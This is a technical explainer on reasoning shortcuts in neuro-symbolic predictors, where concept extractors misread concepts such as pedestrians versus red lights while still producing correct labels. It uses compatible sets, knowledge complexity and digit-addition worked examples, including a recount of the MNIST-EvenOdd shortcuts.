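# Why reasoning shortcuts arise in neuro-symbolic models: knowledge, training data and the training objective

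## What reasoning shortcuts are

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks with explicit rules. One common design is the neuro-symbolic predictor (NeSy predictor). Its neural network recognises a few named properties of an input, such as "red light" or "pedestrian" in a picture of a road, and fixed rules then derive a decision from those properties. A reasoning shortcut is a fault in which the model reaches the right decision even though the network has got the properties wrong. For example, a driving model may stop for every pedestrian because its network classifies each one as a red light.

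A reasoning shortcut does no harm as long as the model does only the task it learned. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the subject, that the model's decisions remain accurate and still comply with the rules. But the shortcut makes the recognised properties less suitable for reuse in other tasks and the model's explanations of its decisions less reliable. Reuse and explanation are two of the main reasons for building such a model instead of an ordinary neural network.

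### The parts of a NeSy predictor

The input is raw data, such as an image from a dashboard camera. Researchers call the named properties concepts and a complete assignment of values to them a concept vector. With two yes-or-no concepts, red light and pedestrian in that order, there are four concept vectors: (0, 0) for a clear road, (1, 0) for a red light alone, (0, 1) for a pedestrian alone and (1, 1) for both. The neural part of the model, the concept extractor, maps the image to a probability for each of the four. The other part, the inference layer, uses prior knowledge to derive the label, which is the task's answer, here "stop" or "go". The prior knowledge, or K, is a set of logical or arithmetic rules that the designers supply in advance.

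An example in the overview by Marconato and colleagues has an extractor that gives a red light the probability 0.9 and a pedestrian the probability 0.2, independently of each other. The four concept vectors then have the probabilities 0.08 for (0, 0), 0.72 for (1, 0), 0.02 for (0, 1) and 0.18 for (1, 1). If the rule is to stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian, the last three vectors all lead to "stop". A predictor with a probabilistic inference layer adds them up and arrives at 0.92. (Architectures differ in how they treat uncertain concepts like these, but they agree once the extractor puts all its probability on one vector.)

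Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct label, which depends only on the sum. An extractor that swaps the two figures, giving 0.2 for the red light and 0.9 for the pedestrian, also gives the correct label a probability of 0.92.

Nothing else in the usual training set corrects the exchange, because the set pairs each input with its label and omits the ground-truth concepts, the values that really hold of the image. They are left out mainly because annotating them takes so much work. A log of the brakes would supply the labels for a whole drive, but somebody would have to look at every frame to mark the lights and the pedestrians. Learning without such annotations is also part of the appeal of neuro-symbolic models. Manhaeve and colleagues introduced DeepProbLog, a language that attaches neural networks to probabilistic logic programs, in *DeepProbLog* (2018). *Neural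 Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) describes training it on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. The program already contained the rule of addition, so the network only had to recognise ten digits, while a purely neural baseline had to learn to classify the two images together. DeepProbLog learned faster and reached a higher accuracy.

A concept called "red light" in the rules of a NeSy predictor may not stand for red lights in the network. Names in an ordinary logic program carry the meaning that the programmer had in mind, but in a NeSy predictor they have no influence on training. The rules use the extractor's output in a certain place, and that output comes to stand for whatever makes the labels come out right. The overview gives an example from digit addition in which the designer sets aside ten outputs for the left digit and ten for the right.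 Since 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 have the same sum, the trained model may use the first ten for the right digit and the others for the left.

### A car that takes pedestrians for red lights

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) uses a driving task to show a possible consequence of this. The car must stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the concept extractor has learned to switch on "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and never to switch on "pedestrian". The table covers all four kinds of scene, and its last two columns belong to a second task, which involves an ambulance.

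| True scene (red light, pedestrian) | What the extractor reads | Car: correct label | Car: label from the faulty reading | Ambulance in an emergency: correct label | Ambulance: label from the faulty reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | go | go | go | go |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | stop | stop | go | go |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | stop | stop | stop | **go** |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | stop | stop | stop | **go** |

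The car predicts the correct label in all four rows. Every new image from the same roads would also belong to one of these rows, so neither a larger training set nor a test set from those roads would expose the fault.

Suppose someone reuses the trained extractor in an autonomous ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, so that it must stop only for pedestrians. The inference layer applies this new rule correctly. But when a pedestrian steps onto the road, the extractor predicts a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on towards the person. The same happens when a pedestrian crosses at a red light. Both errors come from the extractor, which has not changed since the first task, where its label accuracy was perfect.

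Another faulty extractor swaps the two concepts, treating pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians. The car again makes no mistakes. An ambulance with this extractor waits at red lights when the road is clear and drives at a pedestrian when there is no red light. It does stop when both are present, because swapping the concepts leaves (1, 1) unchanged.

Shortcuts can also cause harm when the rules stay the same. If a passenger asks why the car has stopped in front of a pedestrian, an explanation faithful to the model's concepts would be that there is a red light. Shortcuts also affect formal verification. An engineer may want to prove that the vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian, but the proof has to use the model's own pedestrian concept. The extractor in the table never activates that concept, so the statement is true only because its condition is never met.

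### Definition

Informally, a reasoning shortcut occurs when a NeSy predictor gives accurate labels in accordance with the prior knowledge but connects its concepts to the wrong things in the world. The connection between a symbol and what it stands for is called symbol grounding, a term that goes back to a 1990 paper by Harnad. Harnad distinguished being able to give different things different symbols from being able to give each thing its proper symbol. The car that swaps its two concepts can do only the first.

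The exact definition uses only concept vectors, not images. For each ground-truth concept vector g, the knowledge determines a label β(g). Averaging the extractor's outputs over all images whose true concept vector is g gives α(g). The function α is called the concept remapping. For the faulty car, α maps the first column of the table to the second. The intended remapping is the identity, which maps every vector to itself.

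One further term is necessary. The support is the set of ground-truth concept vectors that occur with non-zero probability in the training distribution. A concept remapping α that the extractor is able to produce is then a reasoning shortcut if

- α is not the identity, and
- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support.

In words, the model changes at least one concept vector, but the change never alters the label for any training example. If α sends each vector to exactly one vector, possibly itself, the shortcut is deterministic, like both readings described above. An extractor may also split its probability between vectors. Given a lone pedestrian, it might put half on (1, 0) and half on (0, 1), and a probabilistic inference layer would still predict "stop" with certainty.

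The second condition covers only the support, so a model can have a shortcut even if it predicts every concept in training correctly. If a pedestrian and a red light never appear together in the training data, for example, a model could read the other three scenes correctly and still mistake (1, 1) for (0, 0). Its remapping would then differ from the identity and so count as a shortcut. In 2023 Marconato and colleagues had applied the term to the extractor, defining a shortcut as a distribution over concepts that reaches the highest likelihood in training without matching the true concepts. The overview applies it to the remapping. Readers of a claim that a task is free of shortcuts therefore need to check whether it covers combinations of concepts outside the training data.

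### Difference from ordinary shortcut learning

In ordinary shortcut learning, a model relies on an input feature that accompanies the label in the training data without causing it. A network might learn to stop on wet roads because most of the stopping scenes in its training set come from rainy days. Adding enough stops on dry roads would remove the correlation. A reasoning shortcut can arise without such a correlation. In the driving example, the data may contain every combination of lights and pedestrians, in any proportion and with no wrong labels, and the rule may be exactly right, yet the faulty reading still fits. The model responds to the right object in the picture but assigns it the wrong concept. The two problems are not always distinguished. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) describes reasoning shortcuts as unintended concepts that exploit spurious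 correlations to satisfy the constraints. That description suits training data in which some combinations never occur better than it suits the driving example.

### History

Researchers noticed odd concepts in neuro-symbolic systems before they had a name for them. The overview counts DeepProbLog among the early cases, along with SATNet, a 2019 system that can learn logical rules from examples and had apparently learned Sudoku from pictures of the puzzles. In 2020, Chang and colleagues reported that the original training process had leaked the labels of the individual digits (*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, open version 2023). Without the leak, SATNet solved none of the picture puzzles in the test set. Topan, Rolnick and Si then brought it to full accuracy without leaked labels by adding a self-supervised stage before the main training (*Techniques for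 Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, 2021). Strictly speaking, a model that gets every label wrong has not taken a reasoning shortcut, but the SATNet case belongs to the history because it showed that one can assume little about concepts that nobody has labelled.

The term "reasoning shortcut" in its present sense dates from February 2023. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, a study of models that learn one task after another, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) proved that a predictor maximizes the label likelihood exactly when, for each training example, it gives probability only to concept vectors that satisfy the rules together with the correct label. The true concepts meet that condition, but other concepts may too.

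In one test problem, the model has to decide whether two objects have the same colour. The first task has only grey and red objects, and DeepProbLog learned the right colours for it. On the second task, which has only green and blue objects, the model learned a shortcut that represents the four colours with two concepts. This is enough for both tasks as long as the model never has to compare a grey object with a green one.

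*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, March 2023) formally linked the shortcuts to the optima of the loss function. The longer analysis with the ambulance example followed that year and added a way to count them. Jiang and Bansal had already used the phrase "reasoning shortcuts" in 2019 for a separate problem, in which question-answering programs match keywords instead of combining several facts.

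The overview by Marconato and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in July 2026, brings together a previously scattered literature. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, by Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), restates the question as a constraint satisfaction problem, which means finding all assignments of values that satisfy a list of conditions. It traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints, such as the one between red lights and pedestrians in the driving rule. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (August 2026) builds on this work and opens with the same example, the confusion of pedestrians and red lights.

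### What decides whether a task has shortcuts

In their 2023 analysis, Marconato and colleagues identify four factors that enter their formula for counting shortcuts: the prior knowledge, the support of the training data, the training objective and the concept extractor. It is practical to check them in that order.

The knowledge comes first because one can examine it before collecting any images. It determines which wrong concept vectors lead to a right label. If each label follows from a single concept vector, a model that gets the label right for every concept vector also gets the concepts right. The support of the training data comes second, since the data rule out a remapping only if they contain a scene on which it gives the wrong label. The objective is third. An objective that rewards only correct labels scores all the remaining remappings equally, while an added term may penalise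 some of them. The extractor comes last, because a network that processes each object separately cannot produce every remapping that the first three factors allow.

Anything that passes all four checks is a shortcut that the task permits. A given training run may still end at the intended concepts, which are always among the solutions with the highest likelihood. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge this in the overview, but they also cite nine earlier works in which NeSy predictors trained under standard conditions ended at a shortcut. The next step is therefore to estimate the likely outcome of training. After that, only inspecting the trained model can confirm the cause.

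## List the concept assignments that the knowledge permits

The first step in checking the knowledge is to list each label's compatible set, which contains every concept vector from which the rules derive that label. These sets can be built by applying the rules to each concept vector and recording the vector under the resulting label. A label determines all the concepts if its set contains only one vector, but leaves a choice between vectors if the set contains several.

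### Compatible sets for three rules

In their overview, Marconato and colleagues compare two tasks that share two yes-or-no concepts, C1 and C2, and differ only in the rule. The label is Y = 2·C1 + C2 in one task and Y = C1 OR C2 in the other, where OR gives 1 if at least one of the concepts is 1. The table also covers a fuller version of the driving rule with a third concept, green light. Under this rule, the car may go if and only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. The vectors list the concepts in the order green light, red light, pedestrian.

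| Rule | Label | Compatible set | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 2·C1 + C2 | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| | 2 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| | 3 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Y = C1 OR C2 | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| | 1 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 3 |
| Driving, three concepts | go | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| | stop | (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1) | 7 |

The rule 2·C1 + C2 treats the two concepts as the digits of a binary number, so no two vectors give the same label. A model that predicts 2 with certainty must have assigned (1, 0). If the training data contain all four labels, high label accuracy therefore means high concept accuracy. Under OR, the label 0 still determines both concepts, but (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) all give the label 1. A model could assign (1, 1) to every positive example without losing any label accuracy.

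The driving rule is just as uneven, since "go" is compatible with one vector and "stop" with seven. These numbers depend on the exact wording. The old rule is to stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian. If the designers keep that rule but add the green light to the list of concepts, "go" has two compatible vectors and "stop" has six, because the green light does not affect the label. The extractor could switch "green light" on for every image, or only for lorries, and the labels would still be correct.

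The list also depends on whether a rule runs in one direction or both. "If there is a red light or a pedestrian, stop" does not specify what the car should do on a clear road. Taken literally, it makes (0, 0) compatible with both labels, so all four vectors of the two-concept task are compatible with "stop". The list should follow the rule in the program, even though most people who write such a rule mean "if and only if".

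In digit addition there are 100 pairs of digits and 19 possible sums. The sums 0 and 18 have one compatible pair each, (0, 0) and (9, 9). The number of compatible pairs increases towards the middle of the range, reaching ten for the sum 9. A single rule can therefore determine the concepts behind some labels while allowing several possibilities for others.

For larger tasks, counting is often enough to show that ambiguity is unavoidable. If there are more concept vectors than labels, at least two vectors must share a label. BDD-OIA, a dataset of driving scenes often used in research on shortcuts, has 21 yes-or-no concepts and four yes-or-no actions: move forward, stop, turn left and turn right. That makes 2,097,152 concept vectors but at most 16 combinations of actions. The rules exclude some of the vectors, but far more than 16 remain.

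### Why more data cannot settle the choice

Suppose a label y in the training data is compatible with at least two concept assignments. If the network can represent any mapping from images to concepts, some extractor other than the intended one also reaches the highest possible label likelihood. The intended extractor is then not identifiable, meaning that it is not the only one that reaches the optimum of the training objective.

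The proof constructs such an extractor. For simplicity, assume that each image has one true concept vector and that the labels contain no errors.

1. The intended extractor gives each training image its true concept vector. The inference layer then derives the correct label with probability 1, so no model can have a higher likelihood.
2. Because y occurs in the data, at least one vector in its compatible set is the true vector of some training images. Call this vector c, and let c′ be any other member of the set.
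3. Define a second extractor that agrees with the intended one everywhere, except that it outputs c′ for every image whose true vector is c.
4. The inference layer derives y from c′ just as it does from c. Every image therefore keeps the label it had, and the second extractor reaches the same maximum likelihood as the first.
5. The second extractor nevertheless gets the concepts wrong in every image of c.

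This argument doesn't depend on the number of images, so the result holds even with infinite data. In the driving task, c could be a lone pedestrian and c′ a lone red light. With a probabilistic inference layer, any split of the probability between the two is also optimal, so there are infinitely many optimal extractors.

In the overview, Marconato and colleagues prove a more general version that allows for uncertain concepts. This version builds on the maximum-likelihood condition from Marconato and colleagues' study of continual learning, under which an optimal extractor gives probability only to compatible vectors.

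The third step of the proof requires a network that can treat the images of c differently from all others. A per-object reader, which processes each object separately with the same network, often cannot do this. For example, the pairs (3, 5) and (2, 6) both add up to 8. To read (3, 5) as (2, 6), a per-object reader would have to read every 3 as a 2, including the 3 in 3 + 0. That sum would come out right only if the network read 0 as 1, but then 0 + 0 would give 2. So although the compatible set of the sum 8 has nine members, a per-object reader trained on all pairs of digits cannot misread (3, 5) this way and still get every sum right. A large compatible set therefore suggests that shortcuts may exist, but it proves that they exist only for a network without such limits.

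### Knowledge complexity

In *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) summarized the compatible sets in a single number called knowledge complexity. It is the expected number of concept vectors that are incompatible with the observed label, calculated by multiplying the number of incompatible vectors for each label by the label's probability and adding the results.

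"Go" is incompatible with seven of the eight vectors in the driving task and "stop" with one. The knowledge complexity is therefore

7 · P(go) + 1 · P(stop).

This comes to 4 if both labels are equally common, and to 1.6 if the car has to stop in 90 per cent of the scenes. The highest possible value is the number of concept vectors minus one, here 7, because each label in the data is compatible with at least the true vector. A task reaches the maximum only if every label that occurs has exactly one compatible vector. The rule 2·C1 + C2 always reaches its maximum of 3.

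A higher complexity means that the rules reveal more about the concepts, which is an unusual use of the word. The definition includes the label probabilities because the same rule can be more or less informative on different data. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two training sets for digit addition, each with a single example. In one, the example is a pair of zeros with the sum 0, so the label determines both digits and the complexity is 99. In the other, it is a zero and a one with the sum 1, so the model can exchange the two digits and the complexity is 98.

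The maximum can also be misleading. If every training scene is labeled "go", the driving task reaches 7 out of 7. An optimal model then assigns the right concepts to every training scene, but none of those scenes contains a pedestrian or a red light.

Complexity values below the maximum are hard to compare between rules. Suppose a rule gives each of n concept vectors one of two labels, a of them the first label and b the second. If the labels are equally common, the complexity is ½(n − a) + ½(n − b), which is always n/2 because a and b add up to n. Any such rule on three yes-or-no concepts scores 4, whether it divides the vectors one to seven or four to four. The rules OR and XOR both score 2 (XOR is true if exactly one of the two concepts is true). Yet Yang and colleagues use this pair to show that rules differ. If the label is "false", both concepts must be false under OR, but under XOR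 they could be both true or both false. The measure is more useful for comparing different training sets under one rule, or for checking whether a task reaches the maximum.

The calculation needs no concept annotations. Averaging the number of incompatible vectors over the labels in a training set gives an estimate, and Yang and colleagues bound its error. For the driving rule and 1,000 independently drawn scenes, by their formula, the estimate is within about 0.3 of the true value with at least 95 per cent probability.

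### Perfect labels with unbounded concept error

Knowledge complexity appears in a theorem about two kinds of error. The label risk is the average of −ln p over the data, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The concept risk is the same average, but with p as the probability that the model gives to the true concept vector. Both risks are zero for a perfect model. The value of −ln p is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 6.9 when p is 0.001, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. The shortcut risk is the concept risk minus the label risk.

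Yang and colleagues prove that if the knowledge complexity is below its maximum, there is an extractor with a label risk of zero and an infinite concept risk. The construction above already provides one. A complexity below the maximum means that some label in the data has at least two compatible vectors, c and c′. The extractor that outputs c′ for every image of c gets all the labels right, but it gives the true vector a probability of zero on those images, which makes the average infinite. (Their own proof speaks of an extractor that is wrong on all inputs. That is impossible under the driving rule, where "go" allows only one vector, but errors on some inputs are enough.)

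The concept risk can be infinite even if the extractor makes mistakes on only one kind of scene that makes up a thousandth of the data, because the risk depends on how confident a mistake is as well as how often it happens. If the extractor divided its probability equally between c and c′ on the same images, the concept risk would be at most 0.69. The theorem therefore shows that low label risk does not guarantee low concept risk, but it does not provide an estimate of how many concepts a trained model will get wrong.

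The theorem also assumes that the extractor can be any mapping from inputs to concept vectors. Yang and colleagues go on to consider two restricted families. In one, the most probable concept vector may be at most η times as probable as the least probable one, which keeps the extractor from becoming too confident. The other describes a pre-trained network that gives no wrong vector a probability above some small limit. For both they find that the expected shortcut risk is at most

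½ ln(average size of the compatible set) + a constant.

With equally common labels, the average size of the compatible sets in the driving task is 4, so the first term is 0.69. At maximum complexity the average size is 1 and the first term is zero, but the constant remains. For the family with limited confidence, the constant is ln η plus half the logarithm of the number of concept vectors, which is at least 1.04 in the driving task. It remains even though the actual difference between the two risks is zero when every label has only one compatible vector. The formula supports the idea that smaller compatible sets limit the damage, but it is too loose to predict the damage in a given task.

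In a digit addition experiment from the same paper, Yang and colleagues sorted the sums into an easy and a hard pool and mixed them in different proportions to make six training sets of 30,000 examples each. The average compatible set grew from 7.40 pairs in the first training set (level I) to 8.80 in the last (level VI). If all digits were equally common, it would be 6.7. They trained three predictors five times each on every training set: DeepProbLog; Semantic Loss, which penalises a network for concepts that contradict the rules; and Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth.

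| Average accuracy on single digits | Level I | Level III | Level VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Loss | 33.8% | 21.6% | 8.9% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 39.1% | 19.0% | 7.2% |
| DeepProbLog | 22.9% | 53.2% | 2.8% |

All three did worst at level VI, where their accuracy was below the roughly 10 per cent expected from guessing. The trend fits the theory, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 25 percentage points, and DeepProbLog did worse at level I than at level III, which the paper attributes to instability. At level VI the predictors also got most of the sums wrong, so their poor concepts were not strictly reasoning shortcuts. DeepProbLog at level III is a better example, with 93.9 per cent of the sums right but only 53.2 per cent of the digits. The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of the knowledge,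 because it kept the rule of addition throughout and varied how often each sum occurred, and with it the digits that the networks saw.

An average over compatible sets leaves out how the permitted readings relate to each other. He and Li (2025), in *A learnability analysis on neuro-symbolic learning*, treat each task as a set of constraints on the possible readings and prove that it is learnable if and only if exactly one solution satisfies them all. For tasks with several solutions, they show that the long-run expected concept error depends on how much the solutions disagree. If all of them read the digit 0 correctly, for example, 0 adds no concept error, even though other digits remain ambiguous. Two tasks with equally large compatible sets may therefore carry quite different risks of concept error.

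### Why correct rules can be ambiguous

Knowledge is usually called correct and complete if it assigns the right label to every concept vector. Even then, several concept vectors can have the same label, so a model that learns concepts from labels may not be able to tell which concepts are right. Decision rules are especially likely to be ambiguous in this way because they map many situations to a few actions. For example, someone who sees only that a car has stopped cannot tell whether it stopped for a light or a pedestrian, however well they know the traffic rules.

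Ambiguity typically comes from a pair of interchangeable concepts. Two concepts are interchangeable if swapping their names in the rule leaves its meaning unchanged. "Red light or pedestrian" becomes "pedestrian or red light", which means the same thing. The sum C1 + C2 is also unchanged by the swap. But 2·C1 + C2 becomes 2·C2 + C1, which gives different labels, so its concepts are not interchangeable.

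Extending the knowledge can create new pairs of this kind. In an example from the overview, Marconato and colleagues take the model that confuses pedestrians with red lights and train it further on a task where the car must also stop at stop signs. The model may then treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing, because the new rule, though correct, adds another concept with the same effect as the others.

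A concept may also be interchangeable with the opposite of another. In the three-concept driving rule, "go" requires both a green light and the absence of a red light. An extractor could report a green light whenever there is no red one, and a red light whenever there is no green one. At a junction with no lights at all, it would wrongly report both, but the car would still correctly stop.

Ambiguity can also arise without such exchanges. In the rule "C1 and not C2", C1 and C2 cannot simply be swapped, but (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all make the rule false. Under the driving rule, once there is a pedestrian on the road, the colour of the light no longer affects the label, so the extractor can report any colour. Testing for exchanges is a quick way to find ambiguity, but a rule that passes the test may still be ambiguous. Similarly, the formal condition on swapped concept values in *Constraint-Based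 Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* is necessary but not sufficient for a task to be free of shortcuts. A complete answer requires examining the compatible sets.

### When the rules can be tightened

If the rules are too permissive, adding another can shrink a compatible set by excluding some of its vectors. The new rule is correct only if those vectors never occur in reality, so this remedy is available only if there are true facts about the domain that the rules do not yet contain.

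In the overview, Marconato and colleagues suggest one such fact for driving, namely that a red light and a green light should exclude each other. In the three-concept task, this removes (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which reduces the set for "stop" from seven vectors to five. With equally common labels, the knowledge complexity rises from 4 to 5. If a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light, an extractor that recognises the green light but mistakes pedestrians for red lights would output (1, 1, 0), which the new rule forbids. Marconato and colleagues note that this works only if the training data contain such scenes.

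The improvement is limited because a lone red light and a lone pedestrian both occur on real roads and the car must stop for both, so no correct rule can exclude either vector. The proof of non-identifiability still applies to them. A sufficiently flexible network could recognise pedestrians correctly in front of a green light and mistake them for red lights everywhere else. Even a network that treats pedestrians the same way in every scene could report every red light as a pedestrian. A lone red light would then become (0, 0, 1), which is a permitted vector with the right label. In general, as long as the labels stay the same, no added rule can force an unrestricted extractor to distinguish two concept vectors that both occur and share a label.

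There is little experimental evidence on how much such edits help. The overview surveys ten strategies against shortcuts but lists no test of rule editing on any of its four groups of benchmarks. The rules that Yang and colleagues used for BDD-OIA already include the exclusion of red and green lights, yet DeepProbLog reached an average accuracy of only 57.7 per cent on the concepts, compared with 69.0 per cent on the actions. The exclusion was therefore not enough to make the concepts accurate. It may still have helped, because there was no comparison run without it, and with so many wrong actions some of the concept errors must have had other causes.

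Marconato and colleagues warned in 2023 that experts may not be available to supply further constraints, and that a constraint may rule out the intended concepts along with the unintended ones. At some junctions, for example, a red light for traffic going straight stands next to a green arrow for left turns. If the model has only one concept for each colour, the correct concept vector has both switched on. A rule that excludes this combination makes the correct reading impossible and pushes the network towards a wrong one. BDD-OIA has separate concepts for green lights that apply to left and right turns, which makes the exclusion safer there.

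This remedy is not available for digit addition, because all 100 pairs can occur and a correct rule cannot exclude any of them. A rule that allowed (3, 5) but not (5, 3) would remove the ambiguity between them, but it would also prevent the model from reading an image with the 5 on the left. Replacing the sum with 10·C1 + C2 would give each pair its own label, as 2·C1 + C2 does for yes-or-no concepts. But the task would then be reading two-digit numbers, and a dataset labelled with sums does not contain the necessary labels. Asking for the product as well as the sum would add a second training task. Marconato and colleagues conclude that one cannot meaningfully edit the rule of addition without changing the operation. Protection against shortcuts in addition has to come from elsewhere, such as the choice of training pairs or a network that reads each digit separately.

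## Check which concept combinations the training data contain, and how often

When the rules allow several concept combinations to produce the same label, the training data rule out a wrong interpretation of the concepts only if they contain a combination for which that interpretation gives the wrong label. The set of combinations that occur, called the support, determines whether a shortcut can reach the highest possible label likelihood. Their frequency determines how likely a finite training set is to contain the combinations that rule out shortcuts. A dataset of a million images can still have a small support. Even when every combination occurs, the one that rules out a shortcut may appear only once.

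### How each new sum removes readings

Digit addition with a per-object reader is a convenient case because one can do all the counting by hand. The reader uses the same classifier for both images, so a reading is a list that gives each digit a value from 0 to 9. Let α(4) be the value the reader gives to images of a 4.

Suppose the training data contain only the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The model gets the first sum right whenever α(4) and α(5) add up to 9, which is possible in ten ways, and the second whenever α(3) and α(2) add up to 5, which is possible in six. These choices are independent, so 60 readings fit both sums, but only one of them is correct.

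| Sums in the training data | New condition | Readings left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 | α(4) + α(5) = 9 and α(3) + α(2) = 5 | 60 |
| also 5 + 3 = 8 | α(5) + α(3) = 8 | 6 |
| also 5 + 5 = 10 | α(5) + α(5) = 10 | 1 |

The third sum connects the first two, so the value of α(3) determines the others: α(2) is 5 − α(3), α(5) is 8 − α(3) and α(4) is 1 + α(3). All four values are between 0 and 9 only if α(3) is between 0 and 5, which leaves six possible readings. One of these reads 3 as 2, 2 as 3, 5 as 6 and 4 as 3. It gets all three sums right even though it misreads all four digits. Adding the sum 5 + 5 = 10 forces α(5) to be 5, which determines the other three values.

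More images of the same sums would not have helped. The counts also cover only the four digits that appear in the training data, so the model may still assign any value to a 7.

### Digits as points, sums as lines

The pattern is easier to see in a graph with a point for each digit and a line between any two digits that are added together in the training data. The sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 give two separate lines, and 5 + 3 joins them into the chain 4–5–3–2.

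If the reader's value for one digit is too high by some amount, its value for the digit at the other end of a line must be too low by the same amount, or the sum would be wrong. Along the chain the errors therefore alternate:

α(4) = 4 + s, α(5) = 5 − s, α(3) = 3 + s, α(2) = 2 − s.

A single number s, the offset, describes every reading of the whole chain. The same is true of any connected group of digits, however many sums it contains, unless the group contains a cycle with an odd number of lines. In that case, every digit in the group must be read correctly. If the data contain 1 + 2, 2 + 3 and 1 + 3, for example, reading 1 as s too high makes 2 s too low and 3 s too high, and the last sum then requires 1 to be s too low. Both can hold only if s is zero. A digit added to itself is the shortest such cycle, with one line. A sum that closes a cycle with an even number of lines adds no information.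 For example, every reading that gets 1 + 2, 2 + 3 and 3 + 4 right also gets 1 + 4 right.

The range of possible values limits the offset further. In a group without an odd cycle, the digits fall into two sets, A and B, so that every line runs from one to the other. The number of readings left is

1 + min(9 − max A, min B) + min(min A, 9 − max B).

The two minima are the numbers of possible positive and negative offsets. For the chain above, A is {3, 4} and B is {2, 5}, so the number of possible readings is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The digit range alone can sometimes rule out every wrong reading. The sums 0 + 5 = 5 and 5 + 9 = 14 contain no odd cycle, but they put 0 and 9 in the same set. A positive offset would move 9 above the range and a negative one would move 0 below it, so only the correct reading is left. If the digits form several groups, the total is the product of the counts for each group.

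A dataset from the 2023 analysis by Marconato and colleagues, which contains only the sums 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3, provides a test of the formula. The formula gives two readings, the same two listed in the paper's appendix. The wrong one misreads all four digits, taking 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. Marconato and colleagues trained three predictors with per-object readers on these sums, and all three ended with a concept F1 of about zero (F1 combines precision and recall, with 100 as the best score). That fits the wrong reading, but only the predictor with Semantic Loss also predicted the labels almost perfectly, with a label F1 of 99.5. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks had label F1 scores of about 68 and 67, so they had not fully solved the task.

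Full digit addition includes every digit added to itself, so no reasoning shortcuts remain for an extractor that processes each image separately. A great many remain if the extractor processes each pair of images as a whole.

### The pairs in MNIST-EvenOdd

MNIST-EvenOdd is a version of digit addition that researchers designed to produce shortcuts. (MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits.) According to Marconato and colleagues, the training set contains 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. They list these sums, each of which presumably occurs in both orders:

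- 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12
- 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12

The even digits form the chain 0–6–4–8–2 and the odd digits form the chain 5–1–9–3–7, neither of which contains a cycle. In the even chain, 0 cannot decrease, so 0, 2 and 4 can only move up while 6 and 8 move down. In the odd chain, 9 cannot increase, so 5, 7 and 9 can only move down while 1 and 3 move up. Digits in either chain can shift by at most five.

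| Shift | 0, 2, 4 read as | 6, 8 read as | 1, 3 read as | 5, 7, 9 read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0, 2, 4 | 6, 8 | 1, 3 | 5, 7, 9 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | 2, 4 | 4, 6, 8 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 4, 6 | 3, 5 | 3, 5, 7 |
| 3 | 3, 5, 7 | 3, 5 | 4, 6 | 2, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4 | 5, 7 | 1, 3, 5 |
| 5 | 5, 7, 9 | 1, 3 | 6, 8 | 0, 2, 4 |

No sum connects the chains, so the reader can combine any row for the even digits with any row for the odd digits. That gives 6 × 6 = 36 readings, of which 35 are shortcuts.

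The even chain has six possible readings, one for each value of the digit 8 from 3 to 8, and by symmetry the odd chain also has six. Marconato and colleagues count seven for each chain, which gives the published total of 7 × 7 = 49. They start with ten values for the digit 8 and rule out 0, 1 and 3. But 3 is possible, as the last row of the table shows, because the four even sums become 5 + 1, 7 + 3, 9 + 1 and 9 + 3, all correct. Two of the values they keep are impossible, since reading 8 as 2 would require 4 to be 10, and reading 8 as 9 would require 0 to be −1.

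The difference matters because the published count leaves out the reading in which both chains shift by five. The reader then exchanges 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9, which gets every training sum right and every digit wrong. Of the 36 readings, only this one and the correct one give each digit a different value. The others give at least two digits the same value. For example, if the even chain shifts by one, the reader takes both 4 and 6 for a 5.

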